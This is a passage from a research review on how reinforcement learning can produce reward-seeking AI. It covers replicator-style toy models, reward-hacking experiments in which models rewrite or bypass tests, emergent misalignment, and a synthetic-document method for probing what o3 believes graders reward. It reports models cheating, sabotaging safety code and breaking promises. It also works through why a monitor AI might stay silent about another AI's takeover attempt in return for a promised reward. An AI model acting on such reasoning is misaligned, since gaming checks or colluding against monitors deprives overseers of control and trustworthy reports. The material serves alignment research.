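If the reward has flaws, the motivation that developers want is not among the fittest. For example, a paperclip maker that follows the developers' intent earns 1.0 units of reward an hour, while those with fitter motivations earn 1.3. The intended motivation may still survive, because training stops before only the fittest motivation remains. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning certain hacks that would have raised their reward, simply because they never tried them.

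Training could also change the agent's beliefs without changing its motive. In one example, an AI that wants to help its developers gets a poor reward for refusing to write a faulty test's expected answer into its code. It might conclude that the developers want such answers. A paperclip maker could likewise come to believe that its developers want ducks, and they could correct it by convincing it that they don't. An agent that wants the reward would keep making ducks as long as the grader rewarded it for them.

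Mallen and Shlegeris say that their behavioral selection model would be of little help if training is path-dependent, meaning that the order of events affects the outcome, which they find plausible. For example, an agent that the grader penalizes early for a crude hack may never try a subtler version that would have earned more. A commenter pointed out that the model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives. Selection never stops for agents that keep learning after release, so Mallen suggested asking which motivations would have influence at a particular time.

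### Fitness-seekers and distant rewards

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker, which would give up reward to be selected for deployment. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer an AI control of its own training in an isolated environment and watch what it does. A reward-seeker should in theory set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will try to remove this tendency afterwards. An influence-seeker should decline because accepting could prevent its deployment.

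The test works only if the AI believes the offer. If developers train the AI to pass the test, it may simply learn that such offers are false. Repeatedly removing the reward-seekers that take the offer could also leave the developers with an influence-seeker, which is harder to detect.

It is also uncertain whether these agents would respond to rewards from someone other than their developers, perhaps given long after the work is done. Redwood Research considers an AI that monitors another AI for misbehaviour. The second AI might promise to reward the monitor after taking over if the monitor stays silent. Giving the reward would take almost none of its resources once it controlled the training system, so the promise could be credible.

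Suppose the monitor expects a reward of 1 during the current episode if it reports the attack, and a 0.2% chance of a reward of 1,000 after the episode ends if it stays silent. The expected reward for silence is 2, so a monitor that maximizes total reward, including later rewards, would stay silent. A monitor that counts only rewards from the current episode would report the attack. So would a monitor that values no reward at more than 1, because it would value silence at only 0.002.

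Redwood Research thinks monitors might be too short-sighted to care about such promises. It also suggests that developers could delete the records of a monitor's work, so that nobody could later use them to reward that decision. But developers partly control how long an episode lasts, and an agent that treats its whole deployment as one episode with a shared reward has far more time to seize control of that reward.

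A fitness-seeker that looks further ahead could also act on the hope of rewards that nobody has offered, since it might expect future AIs to take over and reward those that helped them. Carlsmith raised the related possibility that even a short-sighted AI might believe it is in a simulation run by an AI that has already taken over. Redwood Research calls these possibilities speculative and says such agents would in practice behave like schemers. If a paperclip maker reasoned this way, removing every error from its own grader would not be enough to keep it making paperclips.

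An agent might also have motives other than fitness-seeking, and give fitness-seeking less weight as it becomes more confident that it is not in training. Its behaviour could then change after release because it sees evidence that nobody will modify it, even if it finds no new reward. The change would be for the better if its other motives were good, and for the worse if they included a desire for long-term power.

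Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers change the instructions during training to request the behaviour they reward. An agent that exploits a faulty test after being told it may do so is following instructions, so training creates less pressure to replace its instruction-following motive.

In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) warns that developers cannot yet tell in advance whether this works as intended. The method might strengthen reward-seeking and merely tie it to features of the training environment. Puria has a similar worry about removing a model's general knowledge of graders. Models that follow automatic graders to the letter may behave better when they think a person is judging their work. If removing this knowledge makes it harder for them to tell the two situations apart, they might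 become just as literal when working for people. Puria does not consider this the most likely outcome, but gives it as an example of how such an intervention could backfire.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

None of this says when reward-seeking would beat the narrower drives. *Physics of RL* (Meinke, 2026) addresses that question with a toy model. Meinke, an AI safety researcher, sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the agent reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In any other attempt, it relies on what Meinke calls local skill, the habits that earn reward on that task. The expected reward on one task is

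R = pS + (1 − p)L

where p is now the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S is the average reward of such attempts, and L is the average reward of the others. The equations for how these quantities change resemble replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection in which types that do better than average become more common.

The skill gap is S − L. Suppose a paperclip maker gets a reward of 0.6 when it thinks about what the counter will accept (S) and 0.3 when it follows its habits (L). Training will then make it think about the counter more often.

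But each skill improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it. If the agent thinks about the counter in one attempt in a thousand, its habits get 999 times as much practice. They may catch up before reward-seeking has spread, and once S and L are equal, training favours neither kind of attempt. Meinke calls the speed at which a skill improves with practice its learnability. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and local skill improves slowly. It can also win without an initial advantage if the agent gets better at it fast enough.

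When training covers several tasks, practice on one can affect performance or reasoning in another, which is called transfer. Suppose practising reward-seeking on each of 200 other tasks improves reward-seeking on a given task 5% as much as practising on that task itself. Reward-seeking then improves 11 times as fast as it would from training on that task alone. If local skill transfers at 0.01%, the other tasks speed up its improvement by only 2%. The gap between the two rates grows with each additional task.

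Meinke therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skill. For each starting probability there is a critical diversity, the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking dominates after training. The relationship between starting probability and critical diversity is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. An agent that rarely thinks about reward at first needs more varied training before reward-seeking dominates, but in this model no starting probability above zero rules it out.

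Meinke also simulated up to 10,000 tasks that varied in difficulty and similarity to one another, and found the same general pattern. The simulations can't show how many tasks a real developer could safely use, because Meinke rescaled the distances between tasks to make the different versions comparable.

If the prediction is right, training an agent only in one paperclip factory will probably give it the habit of making paperclips, while training it on thousands of jobs with different graders is more likely to produce an agent that works out what each grader rewards. That second agent might make excellent paperclips and still switch to making something else as soon as it learns that the grader rewards that instead.

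The prediction depends on reward-seeking having an advantage. If every grader rewarded exactly what the developers asked for, an agent that tried to follow their instructions might do just as well, and its motive would be just as general. One commenter similarly pointed out that a skill like arithmetic helps with many tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training favours general ways of thinking, including harmless ones.

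Meinke acknowledges that several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. It treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, adds up transfer from different tasks linearly, and lets both skills reach the same maximum. It also assumes that learning to do a task directly doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts at the same task, even though an agent that thinks about the counter still has to know how to bend wire. Meinke expects that including this effect would make reward-seeking more likely, because reward-seeking attempts could use local skill as well as reward-seeking skill.

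Another commenter thought the model needed to include the effort of learning each skill. If one general skill can replace hundreds of local ones, the effort saved might favour reward-seeking even if it is rare at first. But if reward-seeking works only when the agent already has the local skill, the agent would do better to keep improving that skill than to learn reward-seeking.

The longest exchange was about what "reward-seeking" means. A commenter imagined a health coach whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The coach might seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise forever, or give helpful advice. Meinke replied that even the helpful coach could be a reward-seeker, because the only distinction in the mathematical model is between thinking about the grading process and acting in ways that happen to score well.

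The commenter objected that this conflates whether the agent plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. The coach that forces its user to exercise may plan far ahead without thinking of altering its reward, while one without foresight could alter its reward slightly by accident and do so more and more as training reinforced it. Meinke's p does not distinguish agents that plan from agents that act on habit, so it can't predict how suddenly an agent would switch.

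Meinke proposes testing the mathematical model with model organisms, which are language models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Researchers could give a language model tasks on which reward-seeking helps by a known amount, train it on one task at a time, and measure how far reward-seeking reasoning spreads to the others. They could also train on larger sets of tasks to test whether more variety lets reward-seeking take over from a lower starting point.

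### Measuring the pressures in real training

A trait can also spread without earning any reward. Suppose that attempts in which an agent mentions the grader receive an average reward of 0.9, while the rest average 0.7. Training may make these mentions more common even if they contribute nothing to the reward, because they happen to occur in longer attempts that score better for other reasons. Penalizing the mentions would then not address the cause. To choose a remedy, developers need to know which features of the training process make the trait more common.

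Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring these pressures. Van der Weij and colleagues want to replace qualitative arguments about why traits spread with quantities that researchers can compare and test. They checked the framework on several reinforcement learning setups and models, whereas Meinke's equations had not been tested on a language model at publication.

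The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This agrees with Meinke's prediction and with a simple argument about practice. If developers divide the same number of attempts among more tasks, the agent gets less practice at the tricks specific to each task but just as much at a strategy that works on all of them.

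The evidence on whether ordinary training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later training snapshots of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, ran a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Less varied training could explain the difference, but so could a smaller skill gap or a lower starting rate of reasoning about graders. Telling these explanations apart would require training copies of the same model on different numbers of tasks while keeping the total amount of training fixed.

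## Experiments in which further training reinforces a new source of reward

### Early cases in games and simulations

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the developers assumed that an agent with a high score would finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

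The agent had found a source of reward that its developers overlooked. OpenAI did not say whether the agent ever raced properly, so it may have learned to circle without first learning to race properly.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the coin-collecting agent mentioned earlier on CoinRun, a platform game in which only touching a coin earns a reward, of 10. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then fixed the agent's weights and moved the coin, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent was following the same policy as before and had found no new source of reward. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

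A related experiment used a maze with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. Even when Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. Training can therefore leave an imperfect goal in place even when a more accurate one is available. The researchers also examined two components of the CoinRun agent. The component that chose actions had learned to move right, while the one that estimated future reward had learned to value a particular location. Developers who know which outcomes an agent's reward estimates favour may therefore still be wrong about what the agent will do.

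In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied when agents begin to exploit a flawed reward. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards, each an imperfect substitute for the true reward the designers cared about, in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control. With five of the proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward, and with four of those five the drop was abrupt.

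In one of the abrupt cases, a program controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp, so that the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

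These abrupt changes are differences between networks of different sizes, each trained separately, so they don't show a single agent merging considerately and then learning to block the ramp. Pan and colleagues did vary the length of training in the Atari game, where the proxy penalized jerky movement too little. The true reward rose with the proxy at first, but with more training it fell while the proxy kept rising. This shift did come from further training, though only in one simple game.

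Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that developers may not be able to predict such a shift. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the simulations, and more strongly early in training, yet agents still learned to exploit the difference. A proxy that tracks the true reward across an agent's current behaviour may fail for behaviour the agent hasn't tried yet. They also tested detectors that compared an agent's choices with those of a trusted agent, and each detector did little better than guessing on at least one task.

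### When language models learn to cheat

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) report experiments in which a single agent changes its behavior and then changes back. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2, on programming problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed every test earned 3 more. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although no instruction suggested it.

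For about the first ten updates, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own solutions failed. They then switched to writing honest solutions, few of which were correct. From about the 25th update they went back to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message, and this soon became their main strategy. Wu and Tang found the same sequence in five repeats with each model.

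An inspector who looked only at the 20th update would have seen mostly honest attempts. But these models had tried to cheat from the start and stopped because it didn't work, whereas the paperclip maker had never considered ducks. Their return to cheating depended on how much reward they earned from honest work. Phi-4-mini solved enough of the easier problems to stay honest, while Llama 3.2 solved fewer and still went back to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to cheating sooner under a lower limit.

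The reward advantage was constant in the previous section's equations, but in these experiments it changed as the models' skills did. Suppose honest solutions pass 10% of the time and rewriting the tests works 5% of the time, so training favours honest work. If the model then learns to write tests that always pass, cheating becomes ten times as likely to succeed as honest work, even though the developers have changed nothing.

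In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) investigated where a model's first attempts at cheating come from. Their models had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, but could also edit the files that defined the problem and checked the answer. The reward depended on that check, and the researchers separately calculated whether the answer was right. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, six got better at the puzzle and never learned to cheat.

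The researchers then tried starting with supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers without any reward. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every answer that passed the check, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. After finetuning, the models still almost never cheated. But during the reinforcement learning that followed, several learned to cheat routinely, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating in 96% of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat. Some of the models that did had already learned to solve the problems correctly before they switched to cheating.

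Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever cheated when Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning. The loophole and the reward were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the small tendency to cheat that the model had learned from the examples, and Khalifa and colleagues write that "No hidden agenda is required".

The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for the worst-affected model, according to an AI judge that agreed moderately well with human reviewers. On these problems, the models wrote the expected answers into their code instead of altering the checker as before, so they had evidently learned more than one way to cheat. But testing whether they had become reward-seekers would require changing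 their beliefs about the grader.

Penalizing detected cheating helped in these experiments, but whether it works should depend on how well the model can do the task. An honest success earned 1, a failure earned 0, and a cheat earned 1 minus the penalty. With a penalty of 0.75, a cheat earned 0.25, so a model that solved fewer than a quarter of the puzzles would earn more by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could solve many of them, and with the penalties its cheating fell below 20% while its honest performance kept improving.

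In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to have a weak tendency to consult an outside source of correct answers. The models did this at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers then ran ordinary reinforcement learning, with unaltered tasks and rewards. Because the outside answers earned more reward than the models' own attempts, the models came to use the source on 40–98% of inputs like those in training and on 13–30% of held-out inputs.

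In one run, the model never used the source in the first 144 updates, but used it almost every time by the 300th. This fits the earlier mathematical result that training reinforces rare actions slowly at first. Safety tests before or early in the run could easily have missed the habit. The same training did not amplify a weaker version of the habit, so a more rewarding option doesn't always spread within the time available. Lai and colleagues also expect reinforcement learning to leave a planted habit unchanged if it doesn't affect reward, and to suppress one that lowers reward.

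Developers may be able to forecast some of these shifts. The simulator in *SimHack* (2026) predicts when at least half of a model's attempts will involve reward hacking. It uses a few reference runs to estimate how rewards strengthen or weaken each category of behaviour, then simulates training under other settings. Both the initial frequency of hacking and the dynamics of training help predict the outcome. Because the simulator works with categories of behaviour, it could help developers anticipate the use of a known loophole, but not one that nobody had thought to include.

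Larger models also hack more after reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its sibling trained with reinforcement learning, on identical tasks and reports substantially more hacking by R1-Zero. Comparing finished models can't show whether R1-Zero went through an honest period before it started hacking.

### From cheating on tasks to wider misconduct

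An agent that learns to pursue a new source of reward might otherwise go on behaving well, or it might start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, reports that models finetuned on examples of low-stakes cheating went on to cheat in new ways and sometimes behaved harmfully on unrelated matters. Most of the examples were deliberate cheats, compared with 1.2% in Khalifa and colleagues' data. The models imitated these examples rather than discovering the cheating themselves, so the experiment tests the effects of learning to cheat, not how an honest agent comes to do it.

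MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar spread of misconduct after reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Claude models that had learned to exploit programming tasks also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research. Further safety training on conversations eliminated the misconduct in conversation-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

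In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of incomplete repair more closely. They used supervised finetuning, with insecure code, poisonous recipes and false answers as the bad examples instead of reward hacks. Training a model on one such narrow kind of misbehaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. They tested three common remedies and found that each could leave misbehaviour that appeared only in particular contexts.

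The first remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o trained on such a mixture behaved well on ordinary questions, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the researchers asked it to put its answers in a Python template like those in the code examples, 25% of its answers were misaligned. In a separate test, a fifth of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

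Another remedy is to train on good examples afterwards. After training on 10,000 of them, a model that had learned from insecure code passed the standard tests. With the Python template, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, which was about ten times its rate without the template but still low. The good examples had therefore removed much of the misalignment and hidden some of it.

The last remedy is inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues found that wording similar to the training instruction could bring the bad behaviour back later, and so could some instructions that meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when a model trained on its own answers, as it would in reinforcement learning. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when given the original training instruction again, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.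 It gave none in response to harmless or opposite versions of the instruction. Including the model's reasoning in the training examples also helped. Nobody has yet run the full set of tests with reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how much of the problem would remain.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that finetuning on bad examples changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in contexts that resemble those examples. The remedies mainly correct the general tendencies, so the model's behavior can still shift with context, even without a new reward. A paperclip maker that cheated in a factory with red bins, then received safety training elsewhere, might behave well until it saw red bins again.

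### Training that makes good conduct last

The main evidence that good conduct can survive further training comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote training conversations around fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the traits. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

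The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 and declined by a statistically significant amount on three. These evaluations covered deception, reward hacking, scheming and health advice, and other researchers had developed many of them independently.

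The benefits also extended to subjects outside the added training. A model that received this training only on health conversations did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test of cheating at impossible programming tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad conduct in one area worsens conduct in others.

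Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested other explanations for the improvement. A model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly, so exposure to the conversations was not enough. The model with the added traits refused more requests, 23.9% against 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday conversations. But when they compared only cases where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It may also have behaved better because it recognized some of the tests. It did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, which are harder to recognize, though the average gain was only 3.6 points.

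The researchers then tried to undo the good conduct by instructing the models to act as a careless medical adviser. The baseline's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with added training fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally well to an instruction to be a careful adviser, so the added training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

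In a stronger test, Jagadeesh and colleagues finetuned models to give bad medical advice. A model with the beneficial training lost 0.08 on a general measure of misalignment, compared with 0.36 for a model without it. On a set of questions about alignment, the losses were 0.07 and 0.46. The comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning at all, so either the beneficial traits or the large amount of reinforcement learning could explain the difference. They call the evidence preliminary and want the effect studied with more models, other kinds of harmful finetuning and other evaluations.

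*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides some further evidence that alignment can persist through later training. It examines whether a model's alignment depends on the text about AI in its pretraining data, the large body of text used in the first stage of training. Models that became better aligned through this text stayed so when the researchers later finetuned them on ordinary Python programming. The less aligned models also generally kept their level of misalignment. The programming examples put little pressure on either group to change, so this test provides little evidence about the effects of a flawed reward.

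### Why the results differ

The OpenAI results conflict with the cheating experiments less than they seem to. On HealthBench, which tests the kind of advice that the harmful finetuning targeted, the score of the model with beneficial training fell by 0.31, almost as much as the comparison model's drop of 0.35. The beneficial training did little to protect the targeted behavior and mainly kept the damage from spreading to other behavior. If a paperclip maker responded the same way, it might still learn to make ducks, but it would be less likely to start lying to its developers about other things.

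Even this limited spread could be an underestimate, because Dubiński and colleagues' models often looked well behaved until a question resembled the bad examples. Asking the finetuned OpenAI model general questions framed as medical consultations would show whether it had the same weakness.

The experiments also trained the models in different ways. In the cheating experiments, a model had to try a loophole before the reward could reinforce it. The harmful finetuning at OpenAI trained models directly to give bad advice, whether or not they would ever have given it unprompted. A model could resist one kind of training and not the other. A model that almost never tries to cheat is unlikely to discover a loophole, but this protects it much less if someone trains it on examples of cheating.

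*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers an explanation of how alignment can be both fragile and persistent. According to its analysis, strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models both become easier to push in the opposite direction. But earlier alignment training has a lasting effect, so a model that has lost its good behaviour recovers it much faster than it first learned it. Whether researchers find alignment fragile or durable could therefore depend on whether they measure how quickly it is lost or how quickly it returns.

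None of these experiments put a model with trained beneficial traits through further reinforcement learning with a loophole that earned more reward than honest work. Researchers could do this by training Jagadeesh and colleagues' model and its baseline with the same flawed grader, and recording when each began to cheat and how its other conduct changed. If the beneficial training only made cheating rarer at first, it would delay the shift. In the two-action model described earlier, a starting rate of cheating ten times lower makes the shift take about ten times longer.

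The researchers could then repeat the experiment after adding enough demonstrations of cheating that both models start out cheating at the same rate. If both then took up the cheat at about the same time, the protection came mainly from not trying the loophole. If the model with beneficial training took up the cheat just as quickly but stayed honest elsewhere, its training limited the spread of cheating, as the medical results suggest. If it still took much longer, something else in its earlier training was also slowing the change, and the researchers would have to find out what.

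## Experiments that change what a model believes is rewarded

An agent that has never tried a loophole might still change its behaviour because of something it learns about its grader. For example, the paperclip maker might switch to making ducks after reading in a manual that they earn 1.3 an hour. To find out in advance whether it would switch, researchers have to give it that belief without rewarding it for anything, then see what it makes. Højmark and colleagues developed a way to do this with language models and used it in the promise-breaking experiment on o3.

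They needed such a method because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend both make paperclips as long as the grader rewards paperclips and the developers want them. More varied training doesn't necessarily help. Moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixed the coin-collecting agent, because an agent that ran to the end of those levels missed the reward. A reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly still gets the reward, so training doesn't correct it.

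Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that notices it could make a program's tests pass by writing the expected answers into the code, but doesn't because it concludes that a grader would probably catch this. This model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. Meinke, who supervised the study, expects such models to misbehave as soon as they predict that graders are absent, imperfect or hackable. If so, their good conduct would be brittle in the same way as the paperclip maker's, even if they concealed nothing.

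### Implanting a belief about the grader

The simplest test is to state in the prompt what the grader rewards. But models can recognize this as a test, as Højmark and colleagues show with a few hand-picked examples. One model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward it for siding with users. A researcher who looked only at its choice would have missed this and concluded that it cared about users. Another model took the stated preference for a trap. OpenAI accepts that such experiments sometimes detect reward-seeking, but considers them unreliable for measuring it.

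A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable substitute either, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief. Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented texts that treat a claim as established fact. They wrote a description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then extracted facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers finetuned the model under study to predict these documents, much as in pretraining, without any grader scoring its behaviour.

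Most of the claims were about trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to build a Python list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or add the items one at a time in a for-loop. Others were about whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors gracefully or let the program stop. In one invented screencast script, solutions with list comprehensions passed 96% of the code-quality checks used in training. Because neither style is more correct than the other, a shift towards one is unlikely to come from the model's own judgement of the task.

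The documents described what someone rewards or prefers but never showed an AI system acting on that information. If they had, the model might have imitated that system without trying to satisfy the grader.

In early trials, models could state the implanted claims when asked but often ignored them while programming. Earlier researchers had put a tag at the start of each document and mixed in ordinary web text so that models would not keep bringing up implanted facts in unrelated conversations. Højmark and colleagues left out both the tag and the web text to make the beliefs more prominent. A deployed model might instead learn about its grader from a single sentence in a long file, and could well respond less strongly than the models in these experiments.

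### Why a single belief misled the researchers

Højmark and colleagues compared four "authorities", by which they mean parties whose preferences might govern a model's behaviour:

- the grader, an automatic OpenAI program that scores code during reinforcement learning;
- the users, a worldwide community of programmers who work with language models;
- OpenAI's leadership, which stands for the developer;
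- EU law, in the form of invented regulations, which the researchers expected to matter least and used as a control.

The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, implanting one authority's preference at a time. Every authority seemed to have about the same influence. The models' reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had learned from its documents that EU law required list comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote list comprehensions to please them.

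The researchers call this belief transfer. It would also confuse a test of the grader's influence, because a model that cares only about its users might reasonably guess that they want what the grader rewards. This is why Højmark and colleagues settled on the opposite, swapped beliefs described earlier, with a separate copy of the model for each version. For the paperclip maker, the possible results would be:

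| What the agent pursues | Grader rewards ducks, developers want paperclips | Grader rewards paperclips, developers want ducks | Gap in duck-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the grader rewards | Makes ducks | Makes paperclips | Positive |
| Whatever the developers want | Makes paperclips | Makes ducks | Negative |
| Paperclips, from habit or for their own sake | Makes paperclips | Makes paperclips | Zero |

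The researchers matched the two authorities' documents in number, length and tone, so that neither would have more influence just because the model had read more about it.

### The log-odds gap and the broken promise

A difference in percentages is a poor measure when a behaviour is already very common or very rare. If a model uses double quotes 98% of the time, no belief can raise the rate by more than two points. Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate R to log-odds:

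logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

The gap for a behaviour is its log-odds when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it, minus its log-odds when the preferences are swapped. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99.5% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 80%, because each roughly quadruples the odds. The researchers also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, since a rate of exactly 0% or 100% would have infinite log-odds.

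The promise-breaking test applies this method to honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The model then gets a programming task that it can finish only with an editing tool that requires administrator rights. Its supervisor grants those rights only if the model promises never to use the tool. The model can keep its promise and admit that it failed, or break the promise and finish the task.

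As noted earlier, the late snapshot of o3 broke its promise in 87% of runs with a grader that rewards finishing the task and 9% with one that rewards honesty. The log-odds are ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90 and ln(0.09/0.91) = −2.31, a gap of about 4.2. An early snapshot from the same training run broke the promise in 40% and 24% of runs, which gives log-odds of −0.41 and −1.15 and a gap of about 0.75. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty therefore made the odds of a broken promise about 68 times as high for the late snapshot, but only about twice as high for the early one.

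In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

However, the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task left this rate roughly unchanged, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty reduced it to 9%. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its starting rate.

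Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents made honesty and promises more prominent, whichever authority favoured them. An effect that changes both log-odds equally cancels out of the gap, so it can't explain the late snapshot's larger gap. Alternatively, the late snapshot may already have believed that graders reward finished tasks, so documents confirming this added nothing new. On either explanation, a change of belief made a mostly dishonest model mostly honest. If that belief disappeared, the honesty probably would too, and researchers could check this by finetuning the honest copy on the opposite documents.

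The gap also measures only relative influence. If the grader's preference moves the log-odds by g in whichever direction the grader favours, and the leadership's preference likewise moves them by d, the gap is 2(g − d). A model strongly but equally influenced by both preferences would therefore have a gap of zero, and so would a model influenced by neither.

### Tests on models with known preferences

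These results would mean little if the method pointed to the grader for every model. Højmark and colleagues tested this with three model organisms made from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each organism, they instructed the model to act for one of these authorities in a workspace full of conflicting requests, and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that authority were its own aim, and finetuned it on the result.

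On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. For example, the grader-pleasing model used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader favoured them and users opposed them than when the preferences were swapped.

The user-pleasing model partly failed, since its average gap on the other three sets of tasks slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the particular organism rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the user-pleasing model had learned its role least well. Asked directly whom it served, it named users 82% of the time, while the other two organisms named their own authorities 99% and 94% of the time. Its gaps had moved towards users compared with the original model's, but not far enough to change the overall result.

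This explanation is plausible, but it makes the organisms a weaker test of the method. If the user-pleasing model really did put the grader first on those tasks, the training had failed and the method was right; otherwise, the method was wrong. The researchers know what they trained each organism to prefer, but not how far that preference extends to new tasks. The method did detect which way training had moved this organism, so comparing a model before and after training seems safer than relying on the sign of a single gap.

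### How the gap grew during o3's training

For their main comparison, Højmark and colleagues used four snapshots, from early to late, of an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They finetuned 36 models from each snapshot, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested these models on 14 sets of programming tasks.

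Ten of these sets placed the programming task in a morally difficult situation. In one, the model had to write a function that files a safety report for an airline whose sensor readings all exceed the legal limit. The researchers scored only the style of the code, not whether the model reported the readings honestly. The trend over all 14 sets is therefore a trend in coding style, such as the use of quotation marks, loops and error handling. The evidence on honesty comes from the two smaller tests.

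On average, later snapshots of o3 sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, leadership or EU law. The gaps between those three authorities changed comparatively little. This suggests that reinforcement learning did not simply make o3 more responsive to anyone's preferences.

Later snapshots might have learned the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer. Either change would probably have widened some of the other gaps too, but only if the model already gave the authorities being compared unequal weight. Højmark and colleagues examined these and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounts for the increase.

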